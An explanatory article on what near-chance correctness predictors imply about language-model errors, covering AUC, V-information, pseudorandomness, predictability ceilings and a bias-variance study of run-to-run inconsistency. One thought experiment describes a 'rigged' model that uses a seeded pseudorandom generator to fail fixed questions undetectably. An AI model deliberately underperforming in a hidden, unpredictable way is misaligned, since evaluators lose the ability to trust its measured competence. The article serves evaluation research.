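# Do unpredictable model errors mean random behaviour or hidden structure?

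## Predicting which answers a model gets right

A language model's average accuracy is the share of test questions it gets right. Researchers also try to predict whether the model will get each question right, which is called instance-level prediction (an "instance" is one question or task). They mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, then train a classifier, usually far smaller than the model, to predict those marks. This classifier is called a correctness predictor, or an assessor in some papers. Correctness predictors do well in some studies but barely beat random guessing in others, and researchers disagree about what this implies about the model.

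### Why forecast single answers

Much of the interest in such predictions comes from a research programme called "predictable AI". In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Moreno-Casares, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that nobody can check a general-purpose model on every input it might receive. A more modest aim is to find out where the model will succeed and use it only there. A self-driving car that cannot drive in fog is still useful if its owner can tell beforehand which trips it can complete. Zhou and colleagues would put predictability ahead of further gains in performance. They link predictability to safety, to human control and to legal liability, which can depend on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

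In one experiment, four versions of GPT-3 reformatted messy data. The experimenters trained a small predictor to estimate the chance that GPT-3 would get each item right, and skipped every item with an estimate below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures but lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% on all items to 69.2% on those that remained.

Hospitals, schools and companies must decide whether an AI system suits their purpose, often with the means to test it on only a few cases. AIMS, a Stanford University laboratory, gives this as the motive for its contest in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*. Entrants write programs that estimate the probability that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly, without running the system on it. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo,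 2025) mentions other uses for these predictions, including monitoring a system and sending each question to the model most likely to handle it.

### Average accuracy and individual errors

The share of a model's answers that are correct is also the base rate of the correctness labels, the yes/no marks that a predictor has to forecast. Knowing the base rate barely helps to predict which answers are correct. Suppose two models each score 90%. One fails every question that involves a date and no others, so anyone who notices the pattern can forecast its results perfectly. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question, so nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong.

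Zhou and colleagues make the same point with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an expected performance of 62.5%. System A's success depends on how winding the road is and system B's on how foggy it is, so one measurement is enough to predict how either will do. Predicting C or D requires both measurements. For E and F, no simple combination of the two works, and there may be no pattern.

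Their definition of predictability follows from this. Take a family of predictors $\mathcal{F}_b$ with a limited budget $b$ of data, computing power or features. Simplified to one system, its unpredictability is

$$Q(\mathcal{F}_b) = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat p, v)\right],$$

where $v$ is the actual outcome, $\hat p$ the forecast and $S$ a penalty for the gap between them, for instance the squared difference. $Q$ is the penalty that remains even with the best predictor in the family. If the family may use only one feature, system C has a high $Q$; allow two features and the figure drops, although nothing about the car has changed. Some of the penalty may never go away. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who knows the exact odds still pays an average squared penalty of 0.21, because each toss is uncertain. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues accordingly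 describe a perfect assessor as one whose remaining error comes only from the randomness of the system it forecasts.

Average accuracy is easier to forecast than results on single questions. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the accuracy of named AI systems on a benchmark and how hard each question was for a typical system. On four of five large benchmarks, the accuracy estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences in accuracy between systems. The difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

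### How the test works

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, give a clear version of the procedure. A researcher puts a set of questions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the model and compares each answer with a reference answer. The correctness label $z_i$ is 1 if the model got question $i$ right and 0 if it got it wrong. Next, the researcher turns each question into a list of numbers $f(p_i)$, its features. Then comes the training: on one part of the data, the researcher adjusts the settings $\varphi$ of a classifier $h$ to make the total penalty

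$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{training set}} \ell\big(h_\varphi(f(p_i)),\, z_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ grows as the classifier's output departs from the label. Finally the researcher applies the trained classifier to held-out questions, whose labels played no part in the training, and checks its forecasts against what the model actually did. Without the held-out questions the exercise would be worthless, since a flexible classifier can simply memorise the labels it trained on.

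Pacchiardi and colleagues mostly used embeddings as features. These are long lists of numbers that a separate language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. They also tried simple word frequencies. Both kinds of feature depend only on the question, so the forecast can be made before the model answers. Other correctness predictors also use the answer; *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes prompts with and without it. A researcher with access to the model's internals can also use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. A simple classifier trained on activations is called a probe.

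### Computing an AUC by hand

The usual score for a correctness predictor is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Despite the name, it needs no curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score from the predictor than a randomly chosen error. Take six answers, four right and two wrong:

| Answer | Model was | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 |
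| B | right | 0.8 |
| C | wrong | 0.7 |
| D | right | 0.6 |
| E | right | 0.4 |
| F | wrong | 0.3 |

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Error F has the lowest score, so the predictor ranks all four of its pairs correctly. Error C scores below A and B but above D and E, so two of its four pairs are correct. That makes 6 correct pairs out of 8, an AUC of 0.75. A tie counts as half a correct pair, a convention that *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) takes from a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. If C had scored 0.6, the same as D, the total would be 6.5 out of 8, an AUC of 0.81.

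A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every error, and random scores would average 0.5. Below 0.5, errors tend to rank above correct answers. For comparison, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 0.93 for a classifier that used the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, to predict the model's failures on a narrow language task.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a predictor which gives 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.49 to every error earns a perfect AUC, though its probabilities are badly off. They chose the measure because its extreme values do not depend on the proportion of right to wrong answers, which lets them compare results across datasets. Plain accuracy lacks this property. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a predictor that always forecasts success will be correct 90%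 of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC is 0.5, because it gives the right and wrong answer in every pair the same score.

Because the AUC is a count of pairs, it depends on which pairs are included. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), when results from several AI agents were pooled, a predictor that treated every task as equally difficult still reached an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones and many pairs compared a strong agent with a weak one. A score like this is not evidence that anyone can predict which tasks a given agent will fail. The AUC is also undefined when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because there are no pairs to count. *LPDS* (2026) computes a separate AUC for the variations of each maths or logic template, so it has to leave templates where this happens out of its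 average.

### The 200-question example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, getting 180 right (a base rate of 90%) and 20 wrong, and a researcher wants to know whether the errors were predictable. Setting aside 50 questions for the final score would leave only about five errors to score on, so the researcher uses cross-validation. The researcher divides the questions into, say, five folds of 40, trains a predictor on four folds and uses it to score the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has been scored. Each question is therefore scored by a predictor that was not trained on it.

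Random folds could be lopsided, with one error in one fold and seven in another. Researchers often prevent this by stratifying, which here puts 36 correct answers and 4 errors in each fold. They may also need to keep related items in the same fold. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) tested predictors of failure for coding agents, which are AI systems that repair software. They kept all attempts at the same software issue in one fold. Otherwise a predictor could do well on a held-out attempt merely because its training data included other attempts at that issue.

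The researcher in the example gets an AUC of 0.52. If that is a pooled AUC, computed from all 200 scores in one list, there are 180 × 20 = 3,600 pairs, and the predictor ranked the equivalent of 1,872 correctly. Random guessing would average 1,800. The researcher could instead have calculated a fold-averaged AUC, which is the mean of the AUCs within each fold. Either way, 0.52 is barely better than chance.

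### Two disputed conclusions and five other explanations

One possible conclusion is that the model behaves randomly. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, written for a general audience, Schneier and Sanders (2025) say that AI errors come "at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics", but they report no measurements. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their predictors worked less well when trained on some kinds of question and tested on others, and scored poorly in several of these tests. They interpret this as a sign of the "low inner predictability" of language models and suggest that the models' "stochastic nature" might limit how well their answers can be predicted. But they also grant that better features or classifiers might improve the results, so their interpretation is much less certain than the phrase "inner predictability" implies.

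The other conclusion is that no consistent organisation inside the model lies behind its answers. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) makes a similar inference from different evidence. Models in its experiments judged pulley systems, and in one study their answers to mirrored versions of the same item did not agree. The paper infers that even the better-than-chance results were "likely not underpinned by stable internal models". Such inferences call for caution because, as *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) notes, measures of accuracy and consistency deal with outputs and so cannot directly characterise the stability of what is inside the model. The word "structure" tends to blur the two conclusions, since it can mean a regularity in the errors or in the process that produces them.

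An AUC of 0.52 is compatible with both conclusions. It is also compatible with several more ordinary accounts, more than one of which may hold at once:

- The answers vary by chance between runs. If the model has a 90% chance of success on every question, the 20 errors fell where they did by luck, and another run would produce a different set. Shi and Assunção separate such a "bad run" from a hard issue and a weak model, and in repeated trials they found that the same model often solved an issue on some attempts and failed it on others. This comes closest to the claim of randomness, but the researcher in the example asked each question only once and so cannot check it.

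- The features omit what matters. Perhaps the model fails on questions with two negations, and the predictor received only the length and topic of each question. The errors would then follow a strict rule that no classifier could recover from those features.

- The predictor is too simple. Suppose the model fails when a question is long or contains a table, but copes when both are true or neither is. A classifier that just adds up a weight for each feature cannot represent that rule, even with exactly the right features in hand.

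- There are too few errors. Each training round has 16 of them to learn from. In the pooled list, moving a single error from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 180/3,600, or 0.05, which is more than the whole gap between 0.52 and chance. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), which sorts models by whether their confidence signals are usable, ran into the same shortage. When its test used a random half of the questions, only 6 of 20 models kept their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

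- The scoring procedure is biased. Cross-validation involves several predictors, one for each fold, and combining their scores in a single list can push the AUC below what any of them deserves.

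## What it means to call a model's errors random

Calling a model's errors random can mean that its answers change when the same question is repeated, that its errors are statistically independent of certain features of the questions, that the list of errors has no description shorter than itself, or that no efficient procedure can predict that list. One of these claims can be true of a model without the others being true. A correctness predictor's score bears most directly on the claim of statistical independence.

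### Varying answers and independent errors

Language models usually choose each word at random, with more probable words chosen more often, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. These errors can still be easy to forecast. Suppose that a fifth of all questions involve a date, and that a model has a 50% chance of answering each of those correctly and never fails on anything else. It then answers 90% of questions correctly overall. Nobody can say which date questions it will get wrong on the next run. But a predictor that uses only whether a question involves a date has an AUC of 0.94, because every error involves a date and only one in nine correct answers does.

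The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, distinguishes a random process, which involves real chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly series of outcomes. A random process can have an orderly product, as when a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, and a process without chance can produce a disorderly series. The correctness labels from a single run are a product, so a researcher who infers from them that the model's process involves chance may be wrong.

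Independence means that the chance of an error stays the same whatever values the features take:

$$P(\text{error} \mid X) = P(\text{error}).$$

The claim that a model's errors are random is incomplete until someone specifies $X$, the set of features the errors are independent of. Eagle (2005) discusses an example from population genetics in *Randomness is Unpredictability*. A standard law of the field assumes that mating is random. Human mating is random with respect to blood group but not height, which influences who mates with whom. Similarly, a model's errors may be independent of a question's length but depend heavily on its subject.

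### Lists with no shorter description

The third claim is about the list of errors alone. A model's results can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, one digit per question. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If that program is about as long as the string, the string is Kolmogorov random. A string of a million 1s is far from random, since a one-line program prints it. Most strings are random because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

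Correctness labels fit this definition awkwardly. In the 200-question example, the model made 20 errors. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to place 20 errors among 200 questions, so 91 bits are enough to identify the actual one. Ignoring the fixed length of the decoding program, the 200-bit list shrinks by more than half, and it would do so even if a lottery had placed the errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, this problem is general, since the output of a biased process does not count as random by this standard even though every outcome in it happened by chance. A modified definition compares the description's length with the length that the underlying probabilities imply, here about 94 bits, but it requires knowing those probabilities beforehand.

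The list also leaves out the questions. If a model fails every question about dates, and the questions come in shuffled order, its labels look as disorderly as the lottery's. The errors can be described briefly only by referring to the text of the questions.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to search all the strings of a given length and print the first that has no shorter description. That program would itself be a shorter description of the string, which is a contradiction. Finding a compact rule therefore shows that a list of errors is not random, but failing to find one leaves the question open. Schubert (2024), in *Predictability and Randomness*, proves a related result, that an infinite sequence is random exactly when it is unpredictable relative to every predictor a computer could run. A study that tries one classifier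 tests very few of these predictors.

### Orderly processes with unpredictable output

A short program can produce a sequence that no realistic method can predict. Such a sequence is called pseudorandom, an idea that dates to work by the computer scientist Andrew Yao and others in the early 1980s. In the definition that Eagle quotes, "no efficient algorithm can distinguish" a pseudorandom sequence from a truly random one. A pseudorandom generator is a program that uses fixed rules to expand a short number, the seed, into a long pseudorandom sequence.

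A model could be rigged to make errors using a cryptographic pseudorandom generator with a fixed 128-bit seed. For each question on a numbered list, the generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the model answers wrongly whenever that number is below 0.1. The model therefore fails the same questions on every run. Its errors on a million questions can be described in a few thousand bits, enough for the generator and its seed, whereas truly random errors at the same rate would take about 469,000 bits to record. Yet no efficient predictor without the seed would do noticeably better than chance at predicting which questions the model fails. The existence of such generators is unproven, though modern cryptography depends on it.

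The rigged model is artificial, but it shows that errors can be unpredictable in practice even when the process that produces them is deterministic and simple.

### Eagle's account and the main objection to it

Eagle's 2005 paper builds the predictor into the definition of randomness. An event $E$ is random for a predictor who uses theory $T$ when

$$P(E \mid \text{current evidence},\, T) = P(E \mid T).$$

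In other words, the evidence doesn't change the probability given by the theory. In the 200-question example, the theory might be only that the model fails 10% of the time. The errors are random for a predictor if no information it has about a question moves its forecast away from 10%. Such a predictor gives every question the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. On this account, a biased coin is as random as a fair one, which avoids the difficulty with lopsided lists.

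Eagle deliberately makes randomness relative to the predictor. He recalls a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The order of the cups must be random for her, but it need not be random for the experimenters, who have to know it to mark her answers. Eagle also accepts that almost everything is random for a fungus, and perhaps nothing is for a being with unlimited powers of prediction.

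The main objection is that this makes randomness depend on ignorance. Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2014) argue in *On the Unpredictability of Individual Quantum Measurement Outcomes* that a predictor who lacks a better theory may be unable to tell whether an event is predictable, but that this has no bearing on whether it is predictable in principle. Under their definition, an outcome is predictable if there is some way to extract a finite amount of information beforehand and some algorithm that uses it to predict the outcome correctly. The algorithm may sometimes decline to predict, but over repeated trials it must keep making predictions and never be wrong. The failure of any particular algorithm therefore does not show that an outcome is unpredictable.

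Eagle's paper provides material for a reply in its discussion of a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A weak chess player cannot foresee the moves of a much stronger opponent, but Eagle says the moves are not random for the weak player. On Eagle's account, randomness depends on the best theory suited to a whole community of predictors, whether or not anyone has that theory yet. The opponent knows the plan, and the weak player can work it out by studying the game afterwards. The weak player could therefore have reasonably judged the moves random at the time and still been wrong.

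This reply concedes a good deal to the objection. The remaining dispute is about which prediction methods to consider. Abbott and colleagues allow any computable method, while Eagle allows only those that suit the abilities of the predictors in question. The dispute hardly matters to a researcher whose classifier has just scored 0.52, because on either view one classifier's failure doesn't make the errors random. One practical advantage of the relative definition is that anyone who calls errors random has to say which predictor they mean.

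### Measuring the information that a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the predictor into a quantity. They call it predictive V-information, and it measures how much the features tell a limited family of predictors about the label:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X),$$

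$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the correctness label, $X$ the features and $\mathcal V$ the family of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that a predictor $f$, given the features, assigned to the label that occurred. Taking $-\log_2$ turns that probability into a penalty in bits. The penalty is 0 bits for a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50%, and 3.3 bits for 10%. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over questions, and $\inf$ picks the lowest average that any member of the family can approach. This is the unpredictability $Q$ of Zhou and colleagues with a logarithmic penalty.

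The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor has no features. The best it can do is predict the base rate, which gives an average log loss of 0.469 bits per question when the base rate is 90%. V-information is the reduction in this loss when the predictor has the features. It cannot be negative, because the definition requires that predictors in the family be able to ignore the features.

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, which counts any statistical dependence, however hard it is to exploit. With a smaller family, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original from the encrypted text, so both versions have the same Shannon information about, say, the message's topic. For an ordinary language classifier, though, the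 encrypted version has almost no V-information, and decrypting it raises the figure. Processing data can never raise Shannon information, because it adds nothing to what the data already determine, but it can raise V-information by doing computation that the predictors in the family cannot do.

The same idea works for single answers. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define pointwise V-information as

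$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y),$$

where $g$ is the family's best predictor without features and $g'$ its best with them. In practice a researcher trains both and compares their forecasts on held-out data. Take the model with a 90% base rate again. On one of its errors, $g$ gives "wrong" a probability of 0.1. If the features lead $g'$ to say 0.4, they are worth 2 bits on that question. Now take a correct answer to which $g'$ gives only 0.6, where $g$ gave 0.9. The value is −0.58 bits: on this question the features misled the predictor. The average over all questions is the V-information, so a figure near zero can conceal large gains on some questions and losses on others. Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked at the sentences with the lowest values in a dataset of grammatical judgements, and found that some of them had the wrong label. The counterpart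 in a study of model errors would be a correct answer that the marker had counted as wrong.

### Ten features that work only together

The clearest example of a gap between the two kinds of information doesn't involve cryptography. Suppose that every question has ten yes/no features, independent of one another and each evenly split, and that the model errs exactly when an odd number of them are "yes". Half of the 1,024 possible combinations have an odd number, so the error rate is 50%, and the best predictor that doesn't use the features has an average log loss of 1 bit per question. The ten features together determine whether the model errs, so they carry the full 1 bit of Shannon information about its errors.

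If one of the ten features is hidden, it is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever the values of the other nine, and it decides whether the total is odd or even. The chance of an error therefore stays at one half. No group of nine or fewer features carries any information about the errors, so more computing would not help predict the errors from such a group.

A linear predictor, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those that are "yes", does no better than chance even with all ten features. Suppose $k$ of a question's features are "yes". Reversing all ten leaves $10 - k$ "yes", which is odd exactly when $k$ is odd, so the label stays the same. But the reversal reflects the linear score about its midpoint. So for every pair in which a correct answer outranks an error, there is a mirrored pair in which the error outranks the correct answer. Half the pairs are therefore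 ranked correctly, and the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights. The V-information is also zero, because no single feature correlates with errors and so no set of weights improves on predicting 50% every time.

The linear predictor can reach an AUC of 1 if it is given one more feature, which records whether the number of "yes" features is odd. The V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the original ten features already determine the new one. Computing the new feature takes one line of arithmetic and, like decrypting a message, lets the predictor use information that was already there.

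Other families do better than the linear one on the original ten features, and for some of them the amount of data matters:

| Features | Predictor family | Training questions | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nine | Any | Any number | 0.5 |
| All ten | Linear | Any number | 0.5 |
| All ten | Lookup table | 160 | 0.63 |
| All ten | Lookup table | 5,000 | Above 0.99 |
| All ten | Odd-or-even rules | 160 | 1 |

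The lookup table stores the label of each combination in its training data and guesses the rest. After 160 questions, the number available in each training round of the 200-question example, it has stored labels for about 14% of the combinations. The last family contains every rule of the form "the model errs when an odd number of *these* features are yes", with one rule for each possible subset of the ten features. Each training question eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 20 questions, the chance that any wrong rule survives is about one in a thousand.

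### What a score near chance refers to

The model and its errors are the same in every row of that table, yet the AUC ranges from 0.5 to 1. A near-chance score therefore applies only to one combination of features, predictor family and data. An AUC of 0.52 may support the claim that this kind of predictor, after this much training, could barely predict the errors from these features. Calling the errors random adds a claim about all the other combinations.

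Changing only the features can overturn a finding of randomness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a string that the economist David Champernowne constructed in 1933 by writing out the binary numbers in order: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, giving 011011100… In the long run, all blocks of digits of the same length appear equally often, so counting which digit tends to follow which doesn't help predict the next one. But anyone who knows a digit's position in the string can calculate the digit.

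Saying that an input contains almost no usable information about a label requires a threshold for "almost none". *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of tests for datasets, including one that the input contains no usable information about the label. Each test specifies the input or feature, the model family and a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because an estimate from finite data will fall slightly above or below zero even when the true value is zero. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, a small language model could use 0.649 bits of information from the full text and 0.563 bits from offensive words alone, a difference of 0.086 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the offensive words do not contain all the useful information. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, which they also consider legitimate, the conclusion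 is that they do.

The amount of data limits the claim as well. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an estimate of V-information from a sample can be from the true value. The margin is larger for more flexible families of predictors and smaller for larger samples. With 200 questions and predictors whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the part of the margin that depends only on sample size is about 2.5 bits at 95% confidence, more than five times the 0.469 bits there are to explain. The bound covers the worst case, and estimation errors are usually much smaller, but at this sample size the theorem cannot rule out that the features carry a lot of usable information.

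### Whether unusable structure matters

One might reply that none of this matters in practice. Eagle says pseudorandom sequences are "for all practical purposes" as good as random, because nobody can efficiently exploit their pattern. The same might be said of a model's errors if no feasible predictor can use their structure.

For some purposes, it is right to call a model's errors random when no one can predict them. A clinic that wants to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong can act only on the forecasts it has. If those are no better than chance, knowing that the errors follow a pattern doesn't help it choose which answers to withhold.

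Other decisions do depend on the process. The rigged model fails a fixed tenth of the questions, whereas another model might have a fresh 10% chance of failing each question on every run. Without the seed, a correctness predictor scores about 0.5 on both. But if each question is asked three times and the majority answer is used, the results differ. Two or more of the three answers will be wrong only 2.8% of the time for the model that fails by chance, but 10% of the time for the rigged model, because it repeats its errors. So two models can need different remedies even when their errors are equally unpredictable question by question.

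Whether a person can feasibly predict a model's errors also depends on what they know. Anyone who has the rigged model's seed can list its failures in advance, and could give that list to someone who wants the model to fail. With the ten yes/no features, predicting the failures depends on whether someone thinks to count the features.

The premise that no feasible predictor can use the structure is a strong claim. Cryptographers who make that claim about a pseudorandom generator normally support it by proving that predicting the output would require solving a problem they have good reason to think is hard. A classifier's score of 0.52 on 200 questions does not provide that kind of support.

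## Errors that vary between runs and errors that repeat

A correctness predictor may be unable to distinguish a model that always fails the same tenth of its questions from one that has a one-in-ten chance of failing each question every time it is asked. Asking every question again reveals the difference. It also shows the highest AUC the predictor could have reached, because no predictor that works from the question can forecast chance variation between runs.

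### The predictability ceiling

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly on any one run. Suppose a predictor must rank two questions before the model answers them, one with a chance of 0.8 and one with a chance of 0.3. The pair counts towards the AUC only if the model gets exactly one of them right. The easier question comes out right and the harder one wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so it pays to rank the easier question higher. For any two questions, the gap between these probabilities is

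$$p_i(1-p_j) - p_j(1-p_i) = p_i - p_j,$$

which is positive whenever $p_i$ is the larger. The best possible ranking therefore sorts the questions by $p_i$, and its AUC is the predictability ceiling:

$$\text{AUC}^{*} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p - p'|}{4\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the chances for two questions drawn at random, and $\pi$ is the base rate. The ceiling is higher when the chances differ more between questions. A formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the loss from any other ranking. Each pair in the wrong order adds a loss proportional to the difference between its two chances, so swapping a 0.51 question with a 0.49 question adds almost none.

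The following four models all have an accuracy of 50%:

| Chance of a correct answer | Ceiling | Kappa between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 on half, 0.4 on half | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 1.00 | 1 |

We can check the 0.60 by pairing a random correct answer with a random error. The easier half contains 60% of this model's correct answers and 40% of its errors. The probability that the correct answer comes from the easier half and the error from the harder half is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the ideal predictor ranks all of these pairs correctly. The probability that both come from the same half is 0.48, and each of these pairs is a tie, which counts as half. The total is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

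Kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, is a standard measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by luck. For the correctness labels of two runs, its expected value is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

It is 0 when every question has the same chance and 1 when every result repeats. Agreement between runs can be weak even when the questions differ. For the model with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, two runs give the same label on 52% of questions, compared with 50% by luck alone.

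Now suppose that a correctness predictor scores 0.55. For the model with a chance of 0.5 on every question, the best achievable score is 0.5, so the extra 0.05 is luck or a flaw in the scoring. With chances of 0.6 and 0.4, the predictor has covered half the distance from 0.5 to the best achievable score. With 0.9 and 0.1 it has covered an eighth, and with 1 and 0 a tenth. In the last two cases, the predictor has missed most of the regularity.

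The ceiling applies to predictors that see only the question. A predictor that also sees the answer, or activations recorded while the model produced it, has information about how that run's random choices turned out. If a model gets a sum right half the time, nobody can predict from the question whether the next attempt will be right, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer afterwards. A probe, or a predictor that uses the answer's probability, can therefore score above the ceiling.

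### Estimating the ceiling from repeated runs

One run cannot reveal the ceiling. All four models in the table get about half their questions right, and nothing in a single list of labels distinguishes a certain failure from an unlucky one. A second run is enough to estimate kappa, and kappa sets a minimum for the ceiling. If a researcher uses the labels from one run as forecasts for the next, the expected AUC is

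$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2},$$

whatever the base rate. The ceiling is at least this high, since the ideal predictor cannot do worse than a copy of the previous run. It can be higher. At 50% accuracy, a kappa of 0.04 is compatible with a ceiling anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.62.

The researcher with 200 questions, 20 errors and an AUC of 0.52 could run the model a second time. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, the second run should repeat about 2 of the original 20 errors, and 6 or more only about 1% of the time. If instead the second run also has 20 errors and 18 of them match the original errors, kappa is 0.89, and the labels from the original run predict the new ones with an AUC of 0.94. In that case, chance variation could not explain the AUC of 0.52, and the cause would be the features, the classifier, the small number of errors or the scoring.

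Estimating each $p_i$ separately and putting the estimates into the formula for the ceiling overestimates it, because luck makes the estimates differ even when the true chances are equal. For the model with a chance of 0.5 on every question, estimates from two runs give an apparent ceiling of about 0.88, and estimates from 30 runs still give 0.60. A researcher can avoid this by using some of the runs to rank the questions and others to score the ranking. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves an error bound for one method of estimating the best achievable AUC. The slowest-shrinking term in that bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The term is larger when one of the two outcomes is rare.

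### Splitting a model's error into bias and variance

The largest study of how errors vary between runs is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. It examines whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. The title refers to an earlier essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

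Statisticians usually apply the bias–variance decomposition to many models trained on different samples of data. Hägele and colleagues instead applied it to one fixed, trained model that they asked the same question repeatedly. Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average.

The arithmetic is simplest when each run either succeeds or fails. With a chance of success $p$, the expected error $1-p$ splits into

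$$1-p = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Hägele and colleagues used this version for programming tasks, applying it to each of the tests that the model's code had to pass. For multiple-choice questions their main version works with the probabilities $f$ that the model assigns to the options on each run:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(y, f)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\right].$$

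The left side is the average logarithmic penalty against the correct answer $y$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\bar f$ is the geometric mean over runs, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term on the right is the bias and the last is the variance. A version with squared differences gave the same qualitative results.

From these quantities they define error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance:

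$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model never departs from its average behaviour, so every error repeats. In the success-or-failure version, the ratio is the chance that the model, having just got a question wrong, would get it right on a new run. It also equals $\pi(1-\kappa)$, so it depends on accuracy as well as on how well two runs agree. The four models in the table score 0.50, 0.48, 0.18 and 0. A model with a 90% chance of success on every question scores 0.90, although its errors are no more due to luck than those of the model with a 50% chance on every question.

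### Tasks, models and results

The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also included SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software, and a set of questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being switched off. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025, and collected at least 30 answers per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they collected three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as random word choice. When they checked the sample size, the averages over all questions settled at about 30 answers, but the figures for single questions did not necessarily do so.

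The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. This held on every task when the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length. The longer half showed substantially more error-incoherence, while accuracy was similar in both halves.

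However, when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before answering, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is a reason to doubt that length itself makes answers inconsistent. Uncertainty on a particular run may instead lead a model both to reason for longer and to give a less predictable answer.

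The researchers also took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo an action and try again.

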